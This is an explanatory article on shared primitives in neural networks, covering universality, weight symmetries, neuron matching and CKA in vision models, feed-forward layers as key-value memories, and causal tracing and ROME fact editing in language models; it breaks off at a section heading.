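# Primitive operations and representations shared across neural networks

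## What it means for two networks to share a primitive

An artificial neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable settings, called weights. Training starts from random weights and changes them in small steps until the outputs fit a set of examples. Researchers keep finding similar small parts in different networks, even though nobody specifies what a network should compute between input and output, and two networks trained separately on the same examples could in principle reach the same answers by unrelated means. These parts are called primitives, meaning operations or representations small enough to serve as building blocks in many networks or tasks. One example is a component of a language model that continues an earlier passage of text when its opening words recur.

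Most of the evidence for shared primitives comes from mechanistic interpretability, which studies how trained networks produce their outputs. The field's best-known statement of the idea is the last of three deliberately speculative claims in *Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020): "Analogous features and circuits form across models and tasks." Researchers usually call this hypothesis universality.

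### The parts of a network

A network processes its input in layers, each of which turns one list of numbers into another. The list at a given layer and input position is the network's hidden state there. The simplest kind of layer multiplies the incoming list by a matrix of weights, adds a constant to each entry, and applies a nonlinear function to each entry. A common choice is ReLU, which keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero. Each entry in the resulting list is a neuron.

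Architectures for text differ mainly in how they carry information along a sequence. A recurrent network processes one item at a time and computes each hidden state from the new item and the previous hidden state. A transformer, the architecture behind most current language models, lets each position use information directly from other positions through a mechanism called attention. A state-space model, such as Mamba, compresses everything it has processed into a state of fixed size, without using attention.

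Most of the findings concern the transformer, which cuts text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and keeps a running vector for each token, called the residual stream. A layer that receives the vector h first computes h′ = h + Attention(h) and then h″ = h′ + MLP(h′), so each component adds its output to a sum that all later components take as input. The attention part consists of several heads, each of which computes a query, a key and a value at every position. A head compares the query of one position with the keys of others, turns the scores into proportions, and adds the values to the stream in those proportions. The feed-forward layer, or MLP, treats each position separately. It computes W₂σ(W₁h + b₁) + b₂, where σ is the nonlinear function, W₁ usually maps the hidden state to a much longer list of neurons, and W₂ maps the result back to the width of the stream.

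Many neurons have no single meaning, which makes them poor units for comparing networks. Olah and colleagues describe one neuron in an image classifier that responds to cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs. They therefore define a feature more broadly, as a direction in a layer's activations, meaning a weighted combination of one or more neurons. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) broaden the definition further to any geometric structure in the activations that both predicts a concept and has a causal effect on the related behaviour. A circuit is a subset of a network's components, with the connections between them, that carries out one behaviour.

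Testing the causal half of that definition requires intervening on the network. In an ablation, the experimenter removes a component or sets its output to zero and observes what the network can no longer do. Patching replaces an activation with one recorded on a different input. If a head appears to carry a person's name, the experimenter can take its output from a sentence about Mary, insert it while the model processes a sentence about John, and see whether the answer changes to Mary. Barez and colleagues caution that a component that passes either test may be one of several that produce the behaviour together.

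### What may vary and what may stay the same

"The same primitive in a different network" leaves open how different the network is and in what way the primitive is the same.

The smallest difference between two networks is the seed, the random starting point of a training run. Researchers also compare networks that differ in size, architecture, task, or kind of data, such as English and Chinese or text and images, and they compare different parts of a single network. These differences occur in combination. In *Towards Universality*, Wang, Ge and colleagues (2024) compared a transformer with a Mamba model and pointed out that the two cannot start from identical weights, so any comparison of architectures is also a comparison of seeds. They therefore measured two seeds of the same transformer as a reference. Without it, a mismatch between architectures might only be the ordinary mismatch between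 training runs.

Two networks can be the same in at least five ways, and sameness in one way does not guarantee sameness in the next. They may give the same outputs. Their hidden states may have the same geometry, meaning that inputs close together in one network are also close together in the other. They may also contain the same features, follow the same algorithm, or keep a given component in the same location.

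Braun, Grant and Saxe (2025), in *Not all solutions are created equal*, proved that two-layer linear networks, the simplest networks with a hidden layer, can produce the same outputs with different hidden geometries. They derived all the weight settings that solve a given task equally well. In one demonstration, the task was to link items to their places in a hierarchy, and they chose a solution whose hidden states trace the shape of an elephant while the outputs remain correct. Among the solutions with the smallest total weights, however, the training data alone determine all the similarities between hidden states, which rules out the elephant. Networks that have to withstand noise in their weights also lose most of their freedom to vary in geometry. So if separately trained networks share a geometry, something in training beyond the need for correct outputs must favour it.

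This is consistent with *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (2026), which derives functional similarity from representational similarity but defines them differently. There, two representations are alike if they are alike for reconstructing the whole input, which implies that they are alike for any task that depends on the input. This definition concerns what a later layer could extract, whereas Braun and colleagues studied what the later layers of a particular network do extract, which can differ between two networks even when their hidden states are identical.

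Networks can also develop the same attention pattern at the same point in training but in different layers. Trott (2025), in *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research*, followed heads that attend to the immediately preceding token through the training of Pythia, a family of openly released language models, using nine seeds at each of four sizes. The heads appeared at nearly the same time in all the models, after roughly 1,000 training steps or two billion tokens. Their growth curves had an average correlation of 0.99 between seeds of one size and 0.95 between sizes. Their location was much less consistent. In the smallest model, they tended to form in layer 3 or layer 4, depending on the seed. Trott measured only where the heads attend and did not test what the models use them for, so the experiment shows that the attention pattern develops on a common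 timetable but not that the heads have a common function.

On Trott's account, two circuits can correspond in five respects: timing, function, position, relation to other components, and region of weight space. Trott takes function to be the minimum, and probably the only strictly necessary one. Published results that appear to conflict often use different criteria of this kind. *Revisiting the Relation Between Robustness and Universality* (2025) reviews findings for and against universality and notes that they differ drastically in scope and in their criteria for equivalence.

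### Strong and weak universality

*A Toy Model of Universality* (Chughtai, Chan and Nanda, 2023) draws the most useful distinction, between strong and weak universality. Strong universality holds that the same features and circuits arise in all models trained in similar ways. Weak universality holds that models share underlying principles, but each implements them with a somewhat arbitrary selection of features and circuits from a common family of solutions. The paper's small networks, trained on an algebra problem, fit the weak form because they all used the same general algorithm but implemented it with features and circuits that varied with the random seed.

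Barez and colleagues use the words differently. For them, weak universality means that algorithms or recurring computational patterns converge even where the internal representations differ, and strong universality means that the representations themselves approach a common form. Showing that two models' hidden states have matching geometry would support strong universality in their sense. It would not settle whether strong universality holds in Chughtai and colleagues' sense, because we cannot tell from matching geometry which circuits produced it. The terms below follow Chughtai and colleagues.

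The answer determines whether an explanation found in one model will hold in the next. Analyzing a circuit by hand is slow, and researchers have mostly done it in small models. If strong universality holds, that work carries over to the large models people use, and the field can compile the periodic table of features that Olah and colleagues imagined. If universality fails altogether, Chughtai and colleagues argue, researchers should focus on automated methods that can interpret the important models directly. Under weak universality, a researcher who knows the family knows what to look for in a new model, but still has to check which members that model has learned, because they may differ from those in other networks.

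Trott argues that we would still need a theory of which models resemble each other and why, even if automated tools could find the circuits of any new model in an afternoon. That seems right scientifically, although the question would be less urgent in practice because nobody would need to extrapolate from one model to another.

### Why weights cannot be compared directly

Directly comparing the weights of two networks fails as a test for a shared primitive, even when the networks are tiny. Suppose a network has two inputs, two hidden units, one output and, for now, no nonlinear function. If each hidden unit copies one input and both output weights are 1, the input (1, 2) gives the hidden state (1, 2) and the output 3.

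We can rotate the hidden layer by about 53 degrees, using the matrix Q with rows (0.6, −0.8) and (0.8, 0.6), and undo the rotation by changing the output weights to −0.2 and 1.4. The same input now gives the hidden state (−1, 2), and the output is (−0.2)(−1) + (1.4)(2) = 3. The two networks give the same output for every input because W₂W₁ = (W₂Q⁻¹)(QW₁). This identity holds for any invertible matrix Q, so changing the output weights can also undo stretching and shearing of the hidden layer.

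With ReLU on the hidden units, the rotation changes the output. ReLU turns the −1 into 0, and the output drops to 2.8. No other choice of output weights can fix this, because the rotated network maps both the first input and a second input, (0.4, 2.8), to the hidden state (0, 2), while the original network outputs 3 for the first and 3.2 for the second.

Two kinds of weight change leave the network's output the same. The hidden units can be reordered, as long as each unit keeps its incoming and outgoing weights. And because ReLU(αz) = αReLU(z) for any positive α, one can multiply a unit's incoming weights by 10 and divide its outgoing weight by 10. The last row of the table shows both changes applied together.

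| Network | First-layer weights (by row) | Hidden values for (1, 2), before ReLU | Output weights | Output without ReLU | Output with ReLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | (1, 0), (0, 1) | (1, 2) | 1, 1 | 3 | 3 |
| Rotated | (0.6, −0.8), (0.8, 0.6) | (−1, 2) | −0.2, 1.4 | 3 | 2.8 |
| Reordered and rescaled | (0, 1), (10, 0) | (2, 10) | 1, 0.1 | 3 | 3 |

The first-layer weights in the top and bottom rows differ in every entry, and wherever one has a zero, the other does not. Yet the two networks compute the same function, with or without ReLU.

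Godfrey, Brown and colleagues (2022), in *On the Symmetries of Deep Learning Models and their Internal Representations*, showed that every invertible linear map that can be applied before a ReLU layer and cancelled after it is a combination of reordering and positive rescaling. In a trained image classifier, they also transformed one layer, froze the network up to that point and retrained the rest. The network lost far less accuracy after a random reordering and rescaling than after a random rotation. The rule has exceptions in special cases, which Zhao, Walters and Yu (2025) survey in *Symmetry in Neural Network Parameter Spaces*. For example, a ReLU neuron with weight 0 outputs zero for every input whether its constant is 0 or −1, but no rescaling turns the first version into the second.

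A transformer contains both situations. Its feed-forward neurons pass through a nonlinear function one by one, which ties them to their axes. No such function acts on the axes of the residual stream, so the stream can rotate freely. *Output-aware Residual Stream Pruning for Large Language Models* (2026) reviews why. If a feed-forward block is F(x) = W₂σ(W₁x), we can replace W₁ with W₁Qᵀ, W₂ with QW₂, and the input x with the rotated vector Qx. Qᵀ cancels Q before the nonlinear function applies, so the block returns QF(x), the original output rotated. For the whole model's output to stay the same, the input embeddings, all the layers and the final output matrix must share a single rotation, as *ARO* (2026) notes. The steps that rescale the stream between blocks must also work the same way after rotation. RMSNorm, a common version, only divides by the vector's overall size, which rotation doesn't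 change. LayerNorm, another version, also subtracts the mean, which treats one direction differently from the rest, but engineers can rewrite a LayerNorm model in the RMSNorm form.

The seventh entry of the residual stream in one model has no particular relation to the seventh entry in another. Heads within a layer can also be reordered without changing the layer's output, so a head's number has no meaning. A fair comparison has to allow for these differences, but the more kinds of map it allows between networks, the easier it is to find a match. Suppose an experimenter compares two hidden layers, each with 768 entries, on 768 inputs. If each network's hidden states on those inputs are linearly independent, some invertible linear map carries one set exactly onto the other, whatever the two networks compute. A similarity score therefore means little unless the reader knows which maps the method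 allowed and what score unrelated networks would get.

ReLU neurons have few symmetries. If separate training runs differed only by these symmetries, the neurons of two networks could be paired so that each pair was identical up to scale. Godfrey and colleagues confirmed earlier work on image classifiers by finding that the neurons of networks trained from different seeds are not simply reordered copies of one another.

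## Matching units in vision networks, from 2015

### Edge detectors in the first layer

Networks trained to classify photographs learn edge detectors in their first layer again and again. Most of the networks in this section are convolutional, which means that they slide small grids of weights, called filters, across an image and record how strongly each patch matches. Researchers usually treat one filter, with its outputs at all positions, as one neuron or unit. Many first-layer filters look like Gabor filters, which are patches of stripes that fade out from the centre:

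g(x, y) = exp(−(x² + y²)/2s²) · cos(2πx/λ + φ)

Here x runs across the stripes, λ is the width of one light-dark cycle, s sets the size of the patch, and φ shifts the stripes sideways. If φ is 90 degrees and the patch is small, one half of the filter is positive and the other negative, so it responds to an edge between a light and a dark area.

Such filters suit the statistics of natural images because neighbouring pixels usually belong to the same surface and have similar brightness. A filter that compares the two halves of a patch therefore gives an output near zero in most places and a large one where two surfaces meet. A set of these filters at different angles and widths can describe most patches with a few large outputs, which mark the outlines a classifier needs.

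The similarity of neighbouring pixels also affects an image's power spectrum, which measures how much of its variation comes from coarse patterns and how much from fine ones. In natural images, power falls as the patterns get finer. Li, Yosinski and colleagues (2015), in *Convergent Learning*, think this is why first-layer filters for coarse patterns have much larger outputs than filters for fine ones. The spectrum alone can't explain the edge detectors, because shifting the waves that make up a photograph by random amounts removes the edges but leaves the spectrum the same.

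### Pairing neurons by correlation

Li and colleagues tested whether separately trained networks resemble each other beyond the first layer. They trained four networks from different seeds on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, using a design based on the 2012 classifier AlexNet. All four were about 59% accurate. They ran two of the networks on the same images and correlated every unit in one with every unit in the same layer of the other. This method allows for both of the weight changes that leave a ReLU layer's function intact, because correlation doesn't depend on the scale of a unit's output and units can be paired regardless of their order.

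| Convolutional layer | Units per network | Units with no partner above a correlation of 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 96 | 17% |
| 2 | 256 | 37% |
| 3 | 384 | 63% |
| 4 | 384 | 92% |
| 5 | 256 | 75% |

The best pairs were almost identical, but most units in the last three layers had no good match. Those layers have more units than the first, so a shortage of candidates can't be the reason. The percentages come from a single pair of networks and depend on the cutoff for a good match. But in the first layer, units' correlations with their best matches ranged from nearly 1 down to about 0.3, so some units had no good match under any reasonable cutoff.

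A unit without a partner may still be part of a shared group. For example, one network might represent human faces with six filters and another with five, so one-to-one matching would leave one filter unpaired. To test for such groups, Li and colleagues predicted each unit from a weighted sum of the other network's units, with a penalty that pushed most of the weights to zero. On average, each prediction needed 4.7 units in the first layer and 2.5 in the second. In the later layers, the predictions were poor even without the penalty, and the researchers could not tell whether the networks differed there or the fitting had failed.

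They also clustered the units of both networks together, sorting the 192 first-layer units into 43 groups. One group in a later layer had four units from the first network and three from the second, all responding to green objects. Other groups contained units from only one network.

Even the first layers differed in which filters were most active. The two most active filters in one network responded to plain patches of black or light blue, but none of the eight most active filters in two of the others did. The most active edge detector was horizontal in two networks and vertical in the other two. This fits weak universality, since the filters come from a common family of edge and colour filters but each network has its own selection. Researchers later used the same kind of correlation to match neurons in language models.

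### Curves and frequency boundaries

Olah and colleagues looked for shared features by studying individual neurons closely. Besides universality, they claimed that features are the fundamental units of neural networks and that the weights between features form circuits. They held that both features and circuits can be studied rigorously. They modelled their three claims on those the biologist Theodor Schwann made about cells in 1839, and noted that Schwann's third claim turned out to be badly wrong.

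Their main example was a family of curve detectors in InceptionV1, an image classifier. These neurons respond to curved lines with a radius of about 60 pixels. Each responds most strongly to one orientation, and together they cover all orientations. According to *Curve Detectors*, a follow-up article, they fire at only 10% of positions.

Olah and colleagues gave seven arguments that these neurons detect curves. They generated images that maximized a neuron's output, collected the photographs that activated it most, and tested it with artificial curves. When they rotated a photograph, the neuron's response faded and the neuron for the next orientation responded instead. The incoming weights formed a recognizable method for detecting curves, and the outgoing weights connected to detectors for circles and spirals. They also set weights by hand to build a replica that behaved much like the original.

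This is strong evidence about InceptionV1. For other networks, they reported finding curve detectors in every non-trivial vision model they had examined carefully. *High-Low Frequency Detectors* (2021) gives more detail about an unexpected kind of neuron, which responds to fine texture on one side and a smooth area on the other, as when an object in focus stands against a blurred background. The paper reports 15 of these neurons in one layer of InceptionV1 and similar ones in AlexNet, InceptionV4 and ResNetV2-50, always between 29% and 33% of the way through the network. A version of AlexNet trained on Places, a collection of scenes, also had a few candidates.

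The investigators then studied the circuit in InceptionV1, splitting the detectors' incoming weights into two components, one for fine texture and one for coarse. On one side, each detector takes positive input from one component and negative input from the other, and the signs are reversed on the opposite side. They found the same arrangement in AlexNet, InceptionV3 and ResNetV2-50.

Much of this evidence relied on visual inspection. To show that another network had the feature, the investigators placed images generated from its neurons beside those from the most similar neurons in InceptionV1. They gave no similarity score and no estimate of how often two unrelated neurons would look equally alike. The analysis of the weights is less subjective, but they also identified its components by looking at generated images. This method can show that several networks contain a kind of neuron, but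 not what share of a network's neurons have counterparts in other networks, which Li and colleagues tried to measure.

### Comparing geometry instead of neurons

In 2019 Simon Kornblith and colleagues proposed centered kernel alignment (CKA), which compares whole layers without pairing any neurons. Suppose we run two networks on the same n inputs and store their hidden states as the rows of two matrices, X and Y. The layers may differ in width, so we can't compare X and Y entry by entry. But K = XXᵀ and L = YYᵀ are both n × n, so we can compare them instead. The entry of K for inputs i and j is the dot product of their hidden states in the first network, which measures how similarly that network represents them. The entries of L measure the same thing for the second network.

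CKA asks how well the two patterns of similarity agree. As *RL's Razor* (2025) sets out, we first centre both matrices by computing K̄ = HKH and L̄ = HLH, where H = I − (1/n)11ᵀ. This has the same effect as subtracting each neuron's mean. We then treat each matrix as one long list of numbers and take the cosine of the angle between the lists:

CKA = ⟨K̄, L̄⟩ / (‖K̄‖ ‖L̄‖)

The numerator is the sum of the products of matching entries, and ‖K̄‖ is the square root of the sum of the squared entries of K̄. The score lies between 0 and 1.

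CKA is unchanged by rotation and reflection, including any reordering of the neurons, because XQ(XQ)ᵀ = XQQᵀXᵀ = XXᵀ for any orthogonal matrix Q. *Representation Potentials of Foundation Models for Multimodal Alignment* (2025) notes that it is also unchanged by uniform scaling, which cancels in the fraction. *Universality and individuality in neural dynamics across large populations of recurrent networks* (2019) points out that, unlike the older measure SVCCA, CKA can change under other invertible linear maps. A measure unchanged by all invertible linear maps could match unrelated networks when given only a few inputs.

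In a small example, a layer has two neurons, one for animals and one for outdoor scenes, which output 1 if their feature is present and 0 if not. Four images give the hidden states (1, 1), (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0, 0). A second network has only the animal neuron, with outputs 1, 1, 0 and 0. After centring, every value is 0.5 or −0.5, and the rows of K̄ are (0.5, 0, 0, −0.5), (0, 0.5, −0.5, 0), (0, −0.5, 0.5, 0) and (−0.5, 0, 0, 0.5). An entry of L̄ is 0.25 if both images contain animals or neither does, and −0.25 otherwise. The products of matching entries in K̄ and L̄ add up to 1, ‖K̄‖ is √2, and ‖L̄‖ is 1, so CKA is 1/√2, or about 0.71.

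| Second network | Its hidden state for the outdoor animal | CKA with the first network |
|---|---|---|
| Both neurons, rotated by 45 degrees and doubled | (0, 2.83) | 1 |
| Both neurons, animal output multiplied by 3 | (3, 1) | 0.78 |
| Both neurons, animal output multiplied by 10 | (10, 1) | 0.71 |
| Animal neuron only | (1) | 0.71 |

The rotated network gets a perfect score although neither of its neurons stands for animals alone, so a high score doesn't establish that two networks have matching neurons. The network with the tenfold animal output scores practically the same as the one that has lost the outdoor neuron, because the directions with the most variation dominate CKA. But dividing one outgoing weight in the tenfold network by 10 would make it compute exactly what the first network computes, so a lower score doesn't establish that two networks compute different things.

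*System identification of neural systems* (2023) recounts that Kornblith and colleagues found strong correspondence between the layers of networks trained from different seeds. *Revisiting the Relation Between Robustness and Universality* reviews later work that found further weaknesses in the similarity measure they used: a few inputs can dominate the score, and in early layers the choice of inputs may determine it.

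### What 162 vision models share

CKA gives one number for a whole layer and doesn't show what the networks have in common. In *Characterizing universal object representations across vision models*, Mahner, Lam and colleagues (2026) also started from similarities between inputs, but broke them down into separate dimensions they could match one by one. They used 162 models, mostly convolutional networks and transformers, trained on a wide range of tasks and datasets. Each model processed the same 22,248 photographs, 12 for each of 1,854 kinds of object, and they recorded the layer just before the output.

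For each model, they built a matrix S of similarities between photographs and approximated it as WWᵀ, where W has 50 columns and no negative entries. Each column is one dimension, a list with a weight for each photograph. The weights might be high for pictures of food. They then paired the 50 dimensions of each model one to one with those of every other model and scored each pair by the squared cosine between the two lists. Lists without negative numbers always overlap somewhat, so they set a baseline by shuffling the photographs 1,000 times. They rescaled the scores so that the 95th percentile of the shuffled scores became 0 and a perfect match stayed at 1. A dimension's universality is its average score across the other 161 models.

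The scores ran from almost 0 to 0.54, with a mean of 0.196. Repeating the factorization on a single model gave a median agreement of 0.84, so even the most widely shared dimensions scored well below the agreement the method could have detected.

Mahner and colleagues ran random noise, raw pixels and untrained networks through the same procedure. Against the trained models, noise scored 0.030, pixels 0.031 and untrained networks 0.047, so the trained models share something that is not simply present in the photographs. But the untrained networks averaged 0.223 when compared with one another, about as high as the trained models did, so random networks that process the same photographs can agree because of their architecture and the images alone. Agreement between trained networks is evidence of shared learning only because untrained networks don't share the trained networks' dimensions.

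The dimensions that recur mostly represent kinds of things. Volunteers looked at the 64 photographs with the highest weights on each of 1,059 representative dimensions and judged what they had in common. They found no clear pattern in 78% of the least universal dimensions, compared with 4% of the most universal. Of the most universal dimensions, 80% grouped photographs by a concept, such as animals or food, either alone or together with a visual property. Removing a dimension that did not recur damaged the reconstruction of S about as much as removing a universal one, so the dimensions that did not recur were no less important to their own models.

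This is compatible with the edge detectors being purely visual, because the main analysis covers only the layer before the output. When Mahner and colleagues repeated it near the input, volunteers labelled 3% of the dimensions as purely conceptual. Mean universality was 0.377 there and fell steadily towards the output. The scores at different depths have different reference sets, so the comparison is rough, but like the matching results from 2015, it shows the most agreement near the input.

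Mahner and colleagues also concluded that no single design choice explains why some models have more universal dimensions than others. Among 64 models trained on the same ImageNet task, architecture had no significant effect. Neither did using a larger version of ImageNet. Model size was almost unrelated to universality (a correlation of 0.08), although models converge as they grow according to the Platonic representation hypothesis.

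The evidence that the training task doesn't matter is weaker. Among networks with the same architecture and data but different tasks, the type of task explained about 60% of the variation, and networks trained to recognize objects or scenes had the most universal dimensions. Two other comparisons of training methods, with nine and ten models, found sizeable differences that were not statistically significant, as one would expect from such small samples even if the differences are real. A model trained only on faces scored about half as high as one trained on ImageNet, though the two datasets differed in size as well as content.

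The dimensions the models share may instead reflect the visual world. Models with more universal dimensions better predicted activity in the visual cortex of two macaques (a correlation of 0.74) and people's judgments of which of three objects was the odd one out (0.76). Alternatively, the models may share these dimensions because of which models people choose to build. Mahner and colleagues acknowledge that their collection favours systems suited to tasks humans find useful, and that their photographs show everyday objects.

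### Robust training and similarity

Another proposal is that networks converge if training rules out fragile solutions. A tiny, deliberately chosen change to an image can make an ordinary classifier mislabel it. Adversarial training adds such images to the training data, which makes the network more robust. In 2022 Haydn Jones and colleagues reported that robust networks trained on ImageNet have very similar representations even when their architectures differ, and suggested that studying one such network might be enough to understand the others.

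*Revisiting the Relation Between Robustness and Universality* tested this with four similarity measures, including CKA, on three datasets. On the full ImageNet, representations became more alike as robustness increased, according to all four measures. On a 100-class subset of ImageNet and on CIFAR-10, a set of small images, only the measure that compares each image's nearest neighbours showed a significant trend. The original result therefore depends partly on the dataset.

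A second test gave more consistent results. The researchers altered an image of one class until a network represented it almost the same way as an image of another class, which adds only the details that this network relies on. They gave the altered image to a different network. On all three datasets, the more robust the networks were, the more similar their representations of these images were, which suggests that robust networks rely on more of the same details.

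Yet on ordinary images, more robust networks agreed less often about the label. Differences between their representations could not explain this, because by three of the four measures, robust ImageNet networks had more similar representations for the images they disagreed about than for those they agreed on. Much of the disagreement came from each network's final layer, which turns the representation into a label. When the researchers replaced this layer with a newly trained one, the networks agreed more often than before, even though they were less accurate and lower accuracy normally reduces agreement.

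## Feed-forward layers as key-value lookups, from 2020

In *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories*, Geva, Schuster and colleagues (2020) proposed treating each feed-forward neuron in a transformer as an entry in a memory. The neuron's incoming weights are a key, which determines when the entry applies. Its outgoing weights are a value, a vector that the layer adds to the residual stream in proportion to the neuron's activity. Most of the vision studies compared what neurons respond to, while this account also includes what they output. Feed-forward layers hold about two-thirds of a typical transformer's parameters, so the account applies to most of them.

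### The equation and a worked lookup

Leaving out the constants, a feed-forward layer computes

FF(x) = f(xKᵀ)V

Here x is the hidden state, written as a row, and f is the nonlinear function. Each row of K holds one neuron's incoming weights, and the same row of V holds its outgoing weights. The product xKᵀ is a list of dot products, one per key, which measure how well x matches each key. Multiplying f(xKᵀ) by V then adds up the values in those proportions:

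FF(x) = Σᵢ f(x·kᵢ) vᵢ

Suppose a layer has three keys, f is ReLU, and the input is x = (1, 0, 1).

| Key | Dot product with x | Weight after ReLU | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| k₁ = (1, 0, 1) | 2 | 2 | 2v₁ |
| k₂ = (0, 1, 0) | 0 | 0 | none |
| k₃ = (1, −1, 0) | 1 | 1 | v₃ |

The output is 2v₁ + v₃. For the input (0, 1, 1), the dot products are 1, 1 and −1. ReLU turns the −1 into 0, so the output is v₁ + v₂.

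The idea comes from memory networks, an earlier design that also compares an input with keys and adds up values. Memory networks convert the comparison scores into proportions that sum to 1, but feed-forward layers do not, so many entries can contribute strongly at once.

### What triggers the keys

Geva and colleagues studied a 16-layer language model trained on Wikipedia articles, with 4,096 keys in each layer. They sampled ten keys per layer and ran every prefix of every training sentence through the model. For each key, they collected the 25 prefixes that gave it the highest weight. Graduate students then looked for patterns that occurred in at least three of the 25.

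The students found at least one pattern for every key, with an average of 3.6 per key, and 65% to 80% of the texts fitted a pattern. In layers 1 to 9, most patterns were shallow, such as texts ending in "substitutes" for one key in layer 1. In layers 10 to 16, a key's texts more often shared a topic without sharing any wording, as with a layer-16 key for television shows. In a further test on 1,600 keys, deleting the last token of a text changed a key's weight less in the upper layers, which is consistent with this trend.

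Requiring only three texts out of 25 to share a pattern is a low bar. The researchers chose it because randomly drawn sentences would rarely share a pattern, but these texts were selected because their hidden states lie furthest along one direction. Similar texts tend to have similar hidden states, so even a random direction might pick out texts with something in common. *MemoryLLM* (2026) also points out that hidden states already contain information from earlier in the text and can shift a great deal with context, so we can't equate a key with a fixed piece of wording.

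### What the values add

Geva and colleagues interpreted each value by multiplying it by the matrix that turns the model's final hidden state into a score for every token. If a key and its value work together, the token with the highest score should be the one that follows the text that most strongly activates the key. This almost never happened in layers 1 to 10, but from layer 11 the match rate rose quickly to 3.5%, compared with 0.0004% for a token picked at random from the vocabulary.

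That baseline is a weak test of the values, because some words are far more common than others and a rule that always picked "the" would easily beat it too. The best individual cases are more convincing. One value in layer 15 gave its highest score to "part", and "part" was the next word in 92% of its key's top 50 texts, such as one ending "in large". But among the 100 values that favoured one token most strongly, only 46 matched even one of their key's top 50 texts. Values in the lower layers may still be meaningful despite their near-total failure, since those layers may represent words differently from the final one.

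A typical input activated between 10% and 50% of a layer's keys, not a single one as the word "lookup" suggests. In at least 68% of cases, the layer's top token was not the top token of any single value. Adding the values' scores can produce this result. For example, if one value gives three tokens the scores 3, 2 and 0, and another gives them 0, 2 and 3, the sums are 3, 4 and 3, so the middle token has the highest score. When the layer's top token matched that of a single value, it was a common word such as "the" or "of" in 60% of cases.

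The same thing happens when the model adds the layer's output to the residual stream. The stream's top-ranked token usually stays the same, even when the layer ranks a different token highest. When the top-ranked token does change, the new one is rarely the layer's top choice and is more often a third token.

### The same analysis on program code

In *Looking into Black Box Code Language Models*, Haider, Farooq and colleagues (2024) repeated the analysis on two models of program code, each with 327,680 keys. Keys in early layers again responded to particular words, such as "frame", and keys in later layers to broader ideas, such as image processing. Some keys responded to texts with no common theme. The researchers found their examples by searching the trigger texts for particular programming functions and reading a sample, so the examples don't show how common meaningful keys are.

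Haider and colleagues also tested whether the keys affect the model's predictions. In one model, they set to zero the keys that had numpy, a Python library for numerical work, among their top 50 triggers. Accuracy at predicting what follows "np." fell from 61% to 41%, while accuracy on other Python code fell only from 62% to 58%. The damage was less selective for get, a common Java function, where accuracy fell from 48% to 24% on the function and from 80% to 69% on other code. The numpy search matched 114,020 keys, more than a third of the total. They report no comparison with removing equally many keys at random, so it is hard to say how much of the damage came from losing knowledge of numpy specifically.

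### Tracing facts

In *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022) used a form of patching they call causal tracing to look for where a model recalls a fact. In a first run, they gave the model a prompt such as "The Space Needle is in downtown" and recorded all its activations. In a second run, they added random noise to the tokens of "Space Needle", which made the answer "Seattle" less probable. In a third run, they kept the noise but restored one activation from the first run. The increase in the probability of "Seattle" measures how much that activation contributes.

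"Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT" traced 1,000 facts in GPT-2 XL, a model with 1.5 billion parameters. Adding noise to the embeddings of the subject's name lowered the probability of the correct answer by an average of 18.6 percentage points. Restoring the layer 15 hidden state at the name's last token recovered 8.7 points. At that token, restoring feed-forward outputs recovered up to 6.6 points, while restoring attention outputs recovered only 1.6. When the researchers kept the feed-forward outputs in their noisy state, restoring the lowest layers no longer helped. They concluded that feed-forward layers in the middle of the network recall properties of the subject at the last token of its name, and that attention later carries this information to the end of the prompt.

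### Editing facts

To test this account, Meng and colleagues tried to change a fact by changing one feed-forward layer. Their method, Rank-One Model Editing (ROME), treats the layer's second matrix as a memory. A key here is the whole list of neuron weights f(xKᵀ), whereas Geva and colleagues give each neuron its own key. Written for column vectors, the second matrix W returns the output Wk for the key k. To make it return a new output v\* for the key k\* while disturbing other keys as little as possible, ROME replaces W with

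W′ = W + (v\* − Wk\*)(C⁻¹k\*)ᵀ / ((C⁻¹k\*)ᵀk\*)

The matrix C records how neuron weights vary together in ordinary text. Multiplying both sides by k\* reduces the fraction to v\* − Wk\*, so W′k\* = v\*.

In the three-key layer above, the input (1, 0, 1) gives the neuron weights (2, 0, 1). Suppose C is the identity matrix and we want to change the output for this input by a vector d. The squared length of (2, 0, 1) is 5, so the formula adds 2/5 of d to v₁ and 1/5 of d to v₃. The new output is 2(v₁ + 0.4d) + (v₃ + 0.2d), which equals the old output plus d. The edit also changes the output for the input (0, 1, 1) by 0.4d, because that input also uses v₁. In a real edit, C reduces such side effects on ordinary text.

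ROME finds v\* by searching for an output that makes the model give the new answer. In tests on 7,500 false statements, GPT-2 XL gave the false answer a higher probability than the true one after an edit for 100% of the statements and 96.4% of the paraphrases. For similar subjects that the edit should not affect, the true answer was more probable in 75.4% of cases, compared with 78.1% before editing. Ordinary retraining on the new statement also reached 100% on the statement itself, but afterward the true answer was more probable for only 40.4% of the similar subjects.

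One edit changed Pierre Curie's field to medicine in the model. The edited model described him as a physician in several contexts, and it still placed another physicist, Robert Millikan, in astronomy, as it had before the edit. Edits work in only one direction, so "The Space Needle is the iconic landmark in Seattle" and "The iconic landmark in Seattle is the Space Needle" need separate edits.

### Where facts are and where edits work

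Averaged over many facts, edits generalized best in the middle layers, near where tracing had found the largest effects. Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, tested whether this pattern holds for individual facts. They traced 652 facts in GPT-J, a six-billion-parameter model, and edited each fact at several layers. If tracing identifies the best place to edit, an edit at a given layer should work better for facts with a large tracing effect there.

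The correlation between tracing results and editing success was −0.13 at layer 6, where ROME edits GPT-J by default, and close to zero at most layers. The choice of layer alone explained 94.7% of the variation in success, and adding the tracing results raised this to 94.8%.

One possible reason is that the edits nearly always worked. Average success was above 96% at every tested layer except the last, so there was little variation for tracing to explain. But Hase and colleagues also used four editing methods to try erasing facts, strengthening them, and forcing the right answer from a noisy prompt. Tracing explained at most a further 3.2% of the variation, so the high success rate is unlikely to be the whole explanation.

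They suggest that an edit in one layer can override information that the residual stream gathers in others. On this view, tracing may correctly show which activations carry a fact, while a successful edit shows only that a layer can hold a fact, not that it held the fact before. Some later users of ROME skip tracing. *CounterMoral* (2026), which edits moral judgments, applies ROME at a software library's default layer.

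### Fact recall in other transformers

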